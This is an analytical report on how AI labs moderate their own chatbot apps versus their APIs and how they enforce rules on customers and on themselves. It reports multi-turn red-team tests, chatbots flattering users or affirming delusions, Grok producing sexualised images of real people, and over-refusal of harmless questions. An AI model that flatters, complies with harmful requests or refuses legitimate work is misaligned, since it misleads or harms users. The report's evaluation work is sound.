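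GPT-4o's agreement with the humans was not much higher, with a kappa of 0.15 for ChatGPT and 0.18 for Gemini. The judges evidently understood moderation differently. In about half the cases where they disagreed most, the answer contained both real information and a warning. One judge might count the warning as moderation and another as useful context.

The human verdicts have limits too. The two annotators discussed the statements together, so they gave a single joint opinion. Both were co-authors, and the description of their method includes no step to hide which answer came from the app.

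A fourth check used a classifier, a smaller model that the team had trained in earlier work to label a single answer as moderated or not. Its results for ChatGPT and Gemini went in opposite directions. It labelled 86% of ChatGPT's answers as moderated in the app and 26% through the API, but 78% of Gemini's in the app and 89% through the API. The averages, 82% for the apps and 58% for the APIs, seem to support the study's conclusion only because the gap for ChatGPT was much larger.

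The evidence for a difference is therefore stronger for ChatGPT, where both Claude and the classifier found a large one. Part of that difference may be stylistic, since ChatGPT's answers averaged 2,752 characters in the app, about twice as many as through the API, which leaves more room for caveats. But length can't explain everything, because Gemini's answers were shorter in the app and Claude still rated them as more moderated.

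The researchers acknowledge that they did not include a control set of harmless questions. If ChatGPT also added caveats to its answers about baking bread, the difference would lie in its general manner and not in how it treats sensitive subjects.

The researchers also gave the models an instruction that read "You are an expert at responding to statements", followed by a request to respond. Through the API, they sent it as a system prompt. In the app, where they couldn't write the system prompt, they pasted it in front of each statement. The study therefore compared a developer's instruction through the API with a user's instruction in the app, and under OpenAI's ranking the developer's has more authority. The app's answers also reflected the lab's own hidden prompt.

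The researchers asked each question only once per route, so some of the differences could be ordinary variation between answers. The results justify investigating ChatGPT further, but they don't establish that OpenAI or Google applies a stricter content policy in its app.

Lipphardt and colleagues think such a policy would be unfair because people with programming skills and money would get fuller information through the API than students and others who rely on free apps. The difference might be defensible if the API is meant for companies that will add their own safeguards before anyone else sees the answers. But that doesn't justify keeping the difference secret, and the researchers say that neither company discloses one.

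### More refusals or more safety

"Dual Standards" counts both refusing to explain how to kill someone and refusing to say what happened in Tiananmen Square as moderation. The first refusal may prevent harm, but the second only withholds history, so a chatbot that refuses more isn't necessarily safer.

Election questions raise the same problem. AI Forensics' *(S)elected Moderation* describes how Microsoft and Google added a layer that made their chatbots refuse election questions, after investigations and a request for information from the European Commission. Gemini's layer blocked 98% of the test prompts. Refusing that often would prevent many false answers but would also frustrate a voter who wanted to know when the polls closed.

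Steel and colleagues measured safety more directly in May and June 2026 by counting how often chatbots produced something harmful. They used a model to play a determined user who pressed each chatbot for harmful material over up to 20 turns. The requests, in English and French, covered six kinds of harm, including self-harm, terrorism and the bullying of children. Another model judged whether the chatbot had fully complied.

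| Chatbot | Harmful output through the API | Harmful output in the app | Model used through the API | Models used in the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% | GPT-5.3-chat | Mostly GPT-5.3-mini, sometimes GPT-5.5 |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash Lite |
| Claude | 2% | 10% in English, 3% in French | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |

ChatGPT's app did much better than its API, but the app was mostly running a different model, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the app's safeguards or the change of model made the difference. The comparison is cleaner for Claude because its app and API both used Haiku 4.5, at least by name. Claude resisted most requests in both, which suggests that its protection came mainly from training and would carry over to a customer's app. The differences between labs were far larger than the difference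 between Claude's app and its API.

The researchers reached the APIs through OpenRouter, a broker that forwards requests and may send them to servers the lab doesn't run. Many small apps get their models this way, so the results are relevant to them, but the lab's direct customers may see different results.

The app's advantage also depended on the request. When the simulated user wanted help making fake intimate images of a real person, ChatGPT complied in all six attempts in the app and all six through the API. The test didn't involve generating images, so the chatbots could only offer guidance and point to tools.

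The test included Meta AI only as an app. The app produced harmful material in 5% of conversations, one of the best results, and cut off 87% of them. But it blocked harmless opening messages rather than the dangerous requests that came later. The self-harm tests opened with subjects such as coping with pressure at school, so a teenager with an honest question might get no help. Steel and colleagues focused on harmful answers because they expect companies whose chatbots refuse too much to lose out to competitors.

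Across the chatbots, 49 of the 84 self-harm conversations included a helpline or similar resource. In three of those 49, the chatbot also supplied the harmful material, so a test that looked only for a helpline would have passed all three.

### Delusions and flattery

A chatbot may cause harm by encouraging a user's delusions or telling people what they want to hear, even when no one has made a forbidden request. A filter for dangerous content may not detect this.

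Kirgis and colleagues at Princeton compared ChatGPT with the API in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, split equally between the two and between GPT-4o and GPT-5. A model played a user with conspiracy theories, signs of mania or psychosis, or pseudoscientific ideas. Research assistants graded each reply for good behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help, and for bad behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true.

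GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, and it referred the user to outside help about 40 times more often in ChatGPT. GPT-5 behaved slightly worse in ChatGPT, but the gap was much smaller. OpenAI had described the API versions of both models as a way to test how they behave in ChatGPT, so researchers had some reason to expect a closer match.

The API results also changed over time. In October 2025, Kirgis and colleagues used the API to repeat an earlier benchmark's August test of GPT-5, with the same 14 opening prompts. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. By October, the ratio had roughly reversed, although the model's name had not changed. A comparison between an app and an API can therefore go out of date within a few months.

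These findings come from only 14 conversations in each condition, and the human graders agreed only moderately. The researchers got the same main results when they used GPT-5 as the grader instead.

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, run between March and May 2026. The researchers asked seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same questions five times through the app and five times through the API. Across nine sets of questions, the API scored an average of 3.4 percentage points higher than the app, and its answers were slightly more consistent.

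Most of those questions concerned knowledge and reasoning, but one set measured flattery. It used 100 posts from people asking whether they had behaved badly, each paired with a version that reversed who was in the wrong. A chatbot that takes the writer's side in both versions is flattering the writer. On average, the chatbots did this in about 21% of pairs through the API and 33% in the apps. Claude Haiku 4.5 did it in 27% of pairs through the API and 56% in the app. Only GPT-5.3 Instant flattered writers less in the app, and the difference was small.

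An app could therefore refuse dangerous requests more often than the API does and still be worse at telling users they are wrong. A startup's app might be better at this, unless the startup instructed its model to be agreeable.

A startup probably couldn't match the lab's app by copying its system prompt. Wang and colleagues tried this with publicly circulated prompts for five of the systems. The API's answers became less consistent, like the apps' answers, but the average gap in scores fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points, though the prompts may have been incomplete or out of date. Changing the settings that control randomness made no significant difference either.

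The researchers also couldn't confirm that each app ran exactly the same model as the API. They used paid accounts, including ChatGPT Enterprise, so someone with a free account might see different gaps between the app and the API.

### A better test

A better test would use three groups of prompts: harmless questions, sensitive questions with a legitimate purpose, and requests that a chatbot should refuse. It would count wrongful refusals separately from harmful answers. The app would be safer than the API if it refused more of the dangerous requests and answered the harmless questions just as well, but only stricter if it refused more of everything.

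The test would also need more statements than "Dual Standards" used. If the app really is the more moderated of the two in two-thirds of the differing pairs, as GPT-4o judged for Gemini, a sign test would need about 70 differing pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting this. GPT-4o found 27 differing pairs among 100 statements, so the test would need roughly 260 statements. Testing each statement several times would make the results more reliable, but the repeats shouldn't count as extra statements.

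Wang and colleagues' procedure would remove several other sources of error. They turned off memory, began every question in a new chat and sent it to the app and the API within seconds, so that an update was unlikely to affect only one of them. They also removed formatting before scoring. The judges should see the answers in random order without knowing whether each came from the app or the API, and the researchers should check that the judges agree on what counts as a refusal before using their verdicts.

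To find out where a difference comes from, researchers could test the API twice, once with no system prompt and once with the app's system prompt, if the lab publishes it. Any other instruction should go in the user's message in both the app and the API, to avoid the mismatch in "Dual Standards".

Finally, the test should include finished apps from API customers as well as the plain API. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, discuss when researchers can test a copy of such an app instead. They suggest Khanmigo, an educational chatbot built on OpenAI's models, as a good candidate for copying because its underlying model is publicly known. But they warn against using a copy to judge anything the real app's safeguards are meant to control, which rules out copies for most of the questions here.

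Access is a bigger obstacle than cost, because labs' terms may forbid automated use of their apps. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours, partly to avoid triggering bot detection. Steel and colleagues spent only about $42 on API requests, although they also used a university computer.

A lab could run the test without these difficulties, because it knows which model and filters handled each request. It could publish the results in the system card for each new model, with separate figures for the app and the API. A startup could then see which of the app's protections it would have to build for itself.

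## What happens when a customer breaks the rules and when the lab does

In November 2025, OpenAI cut off a toymaker within a week of a report that its teddy bear had talked to researchers about sex. Six weeks later, Grok began producing large numbers of sexualised images of real women and children on X, the social network that xAI had bought earlier that year. xAI kept Grok running and restricted it in stages. Both labs had rules against such material, but xAI, unlike the toymaker, was running its own model.

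### A teddy bear and a campaign bot

Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*. *Trouble in Toyland* (2025), the yearly toy safety report from the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, covered tests of four toys with built-in chatbots. Futurism later recounted that Kumma gave detailed instructions for lighting a fire, told the testers where to find pills and discussed sexual fetishes at length.

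OpenAI said FoloToy had violated its policies, which ban using its services to endanger or sexualise anyone under 18. In an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2025), a spokesperson said these rules "apply to every developer using our API". *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, an article from December 2025, dates the suspension to one day after PIRG published its findings on 13 November, while NPR's story dates it to the following week.

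FoloToy's chief executive told CNN that the company had taken all its AI toys off sale for a safety audit. By December Kumma was on sale again, and it did better when PIRG retested it. OpenAI didn't disclose the terms of the suspension, so outsiders can't tell what FoloToy had to change or whether the bad publicity alone would have been enough to make it act.

OpenAI says it monitors its API for harm to minors, but it acted only after a consumer group bought the toy and talked to it. OpenAI treated the failure as FoloToy's. That is reasonable in one respect, because FoloToy chose to put a general-purpose model inside a children's toy, but OpenAI had trained the model that gave the answers.

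In a similar, earlier case, a political group supporting Dean Phillips, who was running against Joe Biden for the Democratic presidential nomination, released a chatbot in January 2024 that imitated Phillips. A startup called Delphi had built it on OpenAI's technology. The bot's website told visitors that they were talking to an AI, but The Washington Post reported that OpenAI removed Delphi's account within days of the bot's release for breaking its rules against political campaigning and against impersonating people without their consent. Delphi then took the bot down, shortly before the New Hampshire primary.

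In August 2023 the Post found that ChatGPT would write campaign messages aimed at particular groups of voters, which OpenAI's same ban on campaigning forbade. OpenAI said it was working on better ways to detect such requests, and it left ChatGPT available. The cases differ because the whole purpose of Delphi's product broke the rule, while ChatGPT had many other uses. But OpenAI gave its own app time to improve, and as far as we know it gave Delphi none.

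### What labs ask before selling access

PIRG next looked at how easily a toymaker could get access to a model, and published the results in March 2026 as "Not for Kids. Found in Toys." Futurism reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI let the researchers sign up as developers with basic details such as an email address and a credit card number, and asked no substantive questions about what they were building. Only Anthropic asked how the researchers intended to use its models and whether the product was for minors.

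NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* reports that the researchers then built a chatbot that acted as a child's teddy bear on each of OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's platforms. Each took less than 15 minutes, according to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. PIRG also found more than 20 toys that appeared to run on OpenAI's models, although OpenAI had just punished FoloToy for breaking its rules.

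The result is most awkward for Google, whose API terms forbid any app directed at children. Startups that obey the terms give up the children's market, even though they could apparently ignore them and start building the same day. Anthropic allows products for minors if the developer adds safeguards, so a teddy bear built on its platform isn't a breach in itself.

PIRG's researchers built prototypes and didn't sell thousands of toys, so their test couldn't show what a lab's monitoring would have caught later. Still, R.J. Cross, the report's lead author, had grounds for telling NBC News that labs are "very hands-off about the question of safety". OpenAI no longer reviews apps before release, so its main protection against a bad toy is the threat of suspension, and a toymaker has little reason to fear suspension if nobody tests its toys.

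### How xAI limited Grok

People could make images with Grok on X or in the standalone Grok app and website. On X, they could reply to someone's photograph and ask the Grok account to change it, and the altered picture appeared in public under the original post. In the app and on the website, nobody else saw the result unless the user shared it. PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non consensual nude images* (2026) dates the launch of the editing feature to 29 December 2025. The limits that followed did not take effect in both places at the same time.

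| Date | Grok on X | Standalone Grok app and website |
|---|---|---|
| Early January 2026 | X warns users against asking Grok for illegal content | No known change |
| 9 January | Only paying subscribers can get images from the Grok account | Still open to people who don't pay |
| 14 January | xAI blocks all users from having the Grok account edit real people into revealing clothing | Testers can still make sexualised images of real people, Wired reports |
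| 26 March | A Dutch court bars X from offering Grok while people can still misuse it this way | The same court bans Grok from undressing people who live in the Netherlands |
| By 12 July | xAI's usage policy names "nudifying" | The same policy applies |

The paywall of 9 January angered the British government. In a statement reproduced in NEN's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, called it "an insult" that Grok still made such images for anyone willing to pay. The paywall reduced the number of people who could ask for the images and gave X a record of who those people were, but it also meant X was charging for a tool it knew people were abusing.

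xAI's current policy has a rule about this for everyone else. SpaceXSI forbids customers to operate "websites offering violative outputs from our Services in exchange for payment". A startup that used the API to run a paid image editor, and knew that its subscribers were undressing people with it, would be at serious risk of losing access.

Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that the 14 January block also applied to subscribers. The block didn't work very well, and Peters found in *X claims it has stopped Grok from undressing people* that it was still easy to get Grok to put real people into sexualised poses. xAI's own rules were part of the problem. Elon Musk wrote the same day that Grok was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults but not of real ones, so its filters had to determine whether the person in a picture existed,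 which would be unnecessary under a ban on all nudity.

### How many images Grok made

Nobody outside the company has a complete count, but three independent estimates are roughly consistent. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, examined everything the Grok account posted during 24 hours in early January and identified about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). That comes to about 160,000 in a day.

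The New York Times, which covered a longer period, found that Grok posted 4.4 million images in nine days and that at least 41% of them were sexualised images of women, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice. That is about 1.8 million sexualised images, or 200,000 a day. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated three million sexualised images of women and children, LexisNexis (2026) reports. The group extrapolated from a sample covering 11 days and counted a wider range of pictures than the Times did. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* gives the group's share as about 65% of all the images.

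The same group estimated that about 23,000 of the images sexualised children. Vergnolle (2026) describes these as child sexual abuse material in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. The estimate doesn't show how many would meet a given country's legal definition, but xAI's policy bans sexualising children whether or not the images meet it.

Children could also use Grok themselves. Common Sense Media tested it between November 2025 and January 2026 using teen test accounts and rated it an unacceptable risk. Grok had a Kids Mode, but it didn't reliably block sexual or violent material, and the app didn't check users' ages. The organisation called Grok one of the worst chatbots it had assessed, but it gave ChatGPT's teen version the same rating nine months later, so a harsh rating from this organisation is not unusual.

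### Whom xAI held responsible

In early January, X's safety account announced that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). The company has kept to this position. In July it sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, 2026). In November, X said that users had deliberately got around its safeguards and that it had since tightened them.

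The users who asked for these pictures broke xAI's rules, but their efforts to get past the filters can't explain millions of images in less than two weeks. Some no doubt worked hard at it, though most people who undress strangers on a social network are not skilled at defeating filters. xAI also needed only 16 days from launching the editor to announce a technical block on the most common kind of request.

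OpenAI and xAI also assign blame differently. PIRG's researchers asked FoloToy's Kumma bear leading questions, and OpenAI held FoloToy responsible for the answers. If OpenAI had reasoned as xAI did, it would have warned the bears' owners and taken no action against FoloToy.

xAI's written policy took longer to change than its software. The version in force during the scandal banned pornographic pictures of real people, but someone could argue that a woman edited into a bikini was not pornography. The newer wording closes that gap because it covers any change that puts a real person in "an intimate or sexual context". ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Nudifying Real Persons* (2026) first captured the clause on 12 July 2026. xAI may have added it earlier, since that is only the date on which the site recorded it. The penalty remains action against the user's account.

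### What regulators and courts did

California's attorney general sent xAI a cease and desist letter within three weeks of the editor's launch, giving the company five days to confirm what it was doing in response (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*). At least 30 attorneys general then wrote to xAI together, asking it to make Grok incapable of producing nonconsensual, sexually explicit images, delete the existing ones, act against the users responsible, and let everyone on X decide whether Grok could edit their content (Office of the Attorney General for the District of Columbia, *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*).

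The Dutch case produced the strongest order. On 26 March an Amsterdam judge banned Grok from undressing people without their explicit permission and set a penalty of €100,000 for each day of noncompliance (Cyprus Mail, *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images*, 2026). PPC Land reports that the penalty is capped at €10 million for each of three companies. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the judge had justified doubts about whether the measures already taken worked. Offlimits (2026), the charity that brought and won the case, argues that the order applies in effect worldwide, because Grok doesn't check where the person in a photograph lives.

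Regulators have moved more slowly. On 26 January, the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an investigation into whether X had assessed the risks of adding Grok. Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok as a possible risk. In early December the Commission still hadn't decided the case. It had fined X €120 million about seven weeks before opening the case, but that fine was for other breaches, as SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* explains.

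Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened its own investigation into X on 12 January. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) had reached no findings as of its 14 October update. By then, Ofcom had narrowed the case to illegal content, after X fixed a fault that let unverified accounts see some pornography. Ofcom's powers may not cover the standalone Grok app. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports Ofcom's warning that current law limits what it can do about chatbots that aren't part of a social network.

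IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation found explicit material still on the platform in June. In July, the Labour MP Jess Asato asked the High Court in London to order permanent safeguards (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*, 2026). xAI also failed to block a Minnesota law that allows fines of $500,000 (TechSpot, *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps*, 2026).

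In the United States, four people who say Grok made sexualised images of them are suing in San José (KQED, *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*). A judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). Virginia and Oregon filed the first state lawsuits against SpaceX over Grok on 23 November, almost 11 months after the editor's launch, alleging that the companies misled people about their safeguards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*). Neither court has ruled.

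### Meta's rules for its own chatbots

Meta's own rules allowed its chatbots to engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversations. Reuters reported this in August 2025 after obtaining an internal document of more than 200 pages that told staff what the chatbots could acceptably say. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document. Meta confirmed that it was genuine, called the passages allowing such conversations erroneous, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

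Meta's licence for its Llama models forbids developers to use them to exploit or harm children, or to let others do so. Meta can end the licence of anyone who breaks it. The licence doesn't mention romantic conversation with a minor, so a developer could have argued that a chatbot built to Meta's internal standards was within the rules. But that argument would have been risky, and few legal departments would have approved it.

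After the Reuters report, Meta kept its chatbots open to teenagers and said it would retrain the chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with them. In January 2026, five months after the report, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it worked on a new version.

Meta would also have trouble cutting off a Llama developer quickly. Once someone has downloaded the model, Meta can demand that they delete it and can take them to court, but it can't shut off their access.

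### When OpenAI corrected ChatGPT

Labs can move much faster than Meta did. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote, including plainly bad ideas. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

In an unusually frank account of the mistake published that May, OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off, but automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good, and OpenAI released the update. It had no test specifically for flattery. Afterwards it promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to stop a launch, even when the metrics looked good.

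OpenAI acted in three days, about as fast as it did against FoloToy. But the remedy was much less disruptive for OpenAI, which could return to a working earlier version without closing ChatGPT. Users were also complaining loudly about the new version, so going back served both OpenAI's commercial interest and its safety rules. With Grok, by contrast, the feature that caused the harm was drawing people to X.

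In the same month, TechCrunch opened ChatGPT accounts for imaginary users aged 13 to 17 and found that ChatGPT would write erotica for them. OpenAI called this a bug and said it was deploying a fix. This case is closer to Kumma's because ChatGPT's main model at the time was GPT-4o, which Kumma also used, and both products had produced sexual material in tests simulating use by minors. OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access but kept ChatGPT open to teenagers while it worked on the fix.

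OpenAI had some reason to treat Kumma and ChatGPT differently. Kumma was a toy for young children, and OpenAI had to rely on FoloToy to fix it, whereas it could fix ChatGPT itself. These differences justify stopping the toy until someone had checked it, but they don't explain why nobody outside OpenAI had to check ChatGPT before teenagers continued using it.

### Why a lab can't suspend itself

An API customer needs a working key, a secret code sent with each request. OpenAI can cancel the key without the customer's consent, and the customer's app then stops working or switches to another model. OpenAI loses only that customer's fees. Labs can also cut off companies for reasons other than breaking the rules, as the coding startups Cursor and Windsurf have found.

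No one can cut off ChatGPT or Grok the way a lab can cut off an API customer. The lab would have to shut down its own app, lose the income from it and send its users to competitors. As the cases above show, it therefore tends to remove only as much as it needs to quiet the problem.

| Case | Rule at issue | Who exposed it | Time until first action | What the company withdrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
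| FoloToy, OpenAI customer | No sexualising or endangering minors | PIRG | One day to a week after the report | All access to OpenAI's models |
| Delphi, OpenAI customer | No campaigning or impersonation | Press | Days after release | The developer's account |
| Grok on X | No pornographic likenesses or sexualised children | Users and press | 11 days after the editor's launch | Free use, then some kinds of editing |
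| Meta's chatbots | Internal standards that allowed the conduct | Reuters | Before the story appeared | Passages in the standards |
| GPT-4o update | No flattery, under OpenAI's Model Spec | Users | Three days after release | The update |
| Erotica in ChatGPT | Sexual content limits for minors | TechCrunch | By the time the story appeared | Nothing; OpenAI announced a fix |

These six cases are well known and not a random sample. Labs probably warn many customers without cutting them off, and they must also stop some of their own features before anyone outside hears about them, but we can't tell from these cases how often either happens. We also have no case of one lab dealing with the same breach in a customer's app and its own at the same time, though Kumma and ChatGPT come close.

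Outsiders can sometimes impose something like a suspension. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok for a few weeks in January 2026. Three American senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, which would have stopped new downloads, but both apps stayed in the stores. The Dutch order went furthest and barred X from offering Grok at all until the undressing stopped. A charity had to go to court to get the order, which came 87 days after the editor's launch.

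### Whether outside pressure makes up for it

A lab can reply that it faces more scrutiny and larger penalties than its customers do. Reporters test ChatGPT and Grok constantly, while hardly anyone had heard of FoloToy before PIRG bought its bear. A regulator with limited staff will also pursue a company with millions of users before a toymaker in Singapore. Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the maximum penalties as $2,500 for each wilful violation in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon. Both states also want the companies to hand over what they gained.

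A lab can face a larger penalty than an API customer. FoloToy was off the market for a few weeks at most, and no regulator is known to have fined it. If xAI loses several of its cases, it could pay far more than any API customer has lost through a suspension.

Penalties for labs are also much less certain and come later. OpenAI stopped Kumma's access before most parents could have read about it. By the time Virginia and Oregon sued, the pictures of their residents had been online for most of a year. xAI has protections that a customer lacks. Ofcom must show X its provisional findings and let it respond before reaching a decision, whereas Delphi could argue its case only after losing its account.

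Small customers don't escape the law either. A parent could sue FoloToy, and a consumer regulator could order a recall. An API customer can therefore face the lab's penalty as well as outside penalties, while a lab faces only the outside ones. Outside pressure partly makes up for this difference when a scandal is as large as Grok's. It does much less when no journalist writes about the failure, as with an ordinary case of failing to warn one teenager's parents.

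### What the labs publish about enforcement

Labs release some figures on enforcement, mostly as totals. OpenAI said it sent 75,027 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2025, up from 947 in the first half of 2024. The increase could reflect more abuse, more users, the spread of image uploads or better detection. OpenAI gave a single total, so readers couldn't tell how many reports came from ChatGPT and how many from API customers' apps.

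Anthropic's transparency hub lists the number of banned accounts, appeals and successful appeals for each half-year. These figures too have combined Claude's users with API customers. OpenAI also publishes case studies of the scammers, hackers and propagandists it has banned. They often give useful detail about what people did with ChatGPT, but OpenAI chooses which cases to include, and they cover only misuse by people outside the company.

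Even separate totals would need careful reading, because one API account may serve a hundred thousand end users, while one ChatGPT account usually serves a single person. To compare the two groups fairly, a lab would have to publish how long it took to act after learning of a problem, what it withdrew, and how many end users the problem affected. It would also have to include faults in its own products, which a count of banned accounts misses. Such a count would include FoloToy as one account, but for Grok's image editor it would include only the users xAI banned for their requests.

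## When labs refuse or delay access for safety reasons

A lab can refuse a customer that has broken none of its rules, or release a new model in its own app but not its API. Labs often give safety as the reason. But the best-known disputes concern coding tools, which labs also sell, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Refusing a coding startup may therefore bring the lab more customers as well as protect the public.

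### Two business decisions at Anthropic

Anthropic gave business reasons for its best-known refusal, in early June 2025, when it cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Windsurf was a startup whose popular code editor let users choose among several labs' models, and news outlets had reported that spring that OpenAI was about to buy it. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had less than five days' notice and had wanted to pay for its full capacity.

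Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at a TechCrunch event that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also said that Anthropic was short of computing power and preferred to use it for lasting partners. After OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July and another startup bought the company, Anthropic restored Windsurf's access to Claude, even though Windsurf's code editor still competed with Claude Code.

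Anthropic's 2026 limits on third-party Claude tools were mostly about price. A Claude subscription costs a flat monthly fee and includes Claude Code, while API customers pay for what they use. The subscription is much cheaper for heavy users, so some outside tools, such as the open-source coding agent OpenCode, let people log in with their subscriptions and disguised their requests as coming from Claude Code. Anthropic blocked this in January. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, said these tools caused unusual traffic and didn't send the diagnostic data that Claude Code does, which made problems hard to fix.

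In April Anthropic stopped letting subscriptions cover OpenClaw, another popular open-source agent. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said Anthropic hadn't designed subscriptions for the way people used such tools. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, who had joined OpenAI by then, complained that Anthropic had copied popular features into its own closed tool and then locked out open source.

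People could still use Claude in these tools if they paid separately for what they used, so Anthropic had withheld only a discount. The missing diagnostic data can't be the main reason for the restriction, although it might also have helped Anthropic notice abuse, because the same tools don't send it when people pay API prices either. The restriction kept the cheapest way of using Claude for Anthropic's own app.

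### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

When a rival lab bought Cursor, OpenAI faced much the same situation as Anthropic had with Windsurf, but it gave a different kind of reason for cutting off access. SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February 2026, wanted a coding agent to compete with Claude Code, Codex and others, according to Fortune (2026). It completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not supply its next model, Astra, at all.

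OpenAI distrusted SpaceX because of two earlier breaches. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Elon Musk took over, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. The admission was about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. OpenAI also linked Astra's name to a post about critical cyber capabilities, which suggests that it considered the new model more dangerous than earlier ones.

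Further distillation was a real risk. SpaceX said in June that it was training a model with Cursor, and the two released Grok 4.5 together in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). A code editor handles a model's answers to many programming problems and can record which ones programmers keep. This data is very useful for training a rival coding model.

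Shah and Kalia report in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* that Musk replied that he "couldn't care less". Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, was more conciliatory and said that Cursor was talking to OpenAI. He said that OpenAI accounted for only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, but that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be neutral infrastructure for its business.

Hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Anthropic competes with Cursor too, so it had a similar commercial reason to leave. It evidently thought the business was worth keeping, though it also had a partnership with SpaceX to protect.

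OpenAI never cut Cursor off. It extended the 12 November deadline when that day arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement, which Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) describes as a reversal of the earlier plan. Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. According to Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (2026), OpenAI said the agreement contains stronger protections for the use of its models and their outputs, and that technical progress by both companies had made the agreement possible.

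The agreement makes it less likely that OpenAI simply wanted to weaken a competitor, since OpenAI ended up supplying that competitor with its strongest model. It also shows that OpenAI could accept something less drastic than a cutoff. Perhaps SpaceX agreed to the protections only because OpenAI had threatened to leave, in which case the threat worked as a safety measure. Or OpenAI may have decided it wanted the sales. Neither company has published the terms, so outsiders can't tell how much SpaceX had to change.

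Even after the planned cutoff, developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in the editor by entering their own API keys and paying standard prices, Constantin notes. OpenAI would then have had a direct contract with each developer and could have cancelled individual keys. But its models' answers would still have appeared inside a SpaceX product, so the cutoff alone would not have removed the risk of distillation.

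### The ban on training competing models

OpenAI feared that SpaceX would distil its models, which it forbids every customer to do. To distil a model, a developer sends it a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains a second model to give similar ones. The second model picks up some of the first one's skills. It learns to refuse dangerous requests only if the developer leaves the refusals in the training data, and they are easy to filter out. OpenAI's filters, account checks and reviewers don't carry over because they are not part of the model.

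OpenAI's current usage policy, citing safety, bars customers from using its models to write training data or tasks for a substitute model, to score or rank that model's answers, or to select what it learns from. The ban applies even if the customer is working for someone else and never trains a model itself. It also covers answers that a customer collects during ordinary use of a product and later passes on, as a code editor's owner might. Research, benchmarking and product development are still allowed within these limits.

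In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Like OpenAI, it warned that models copied this way may lack safeguards.

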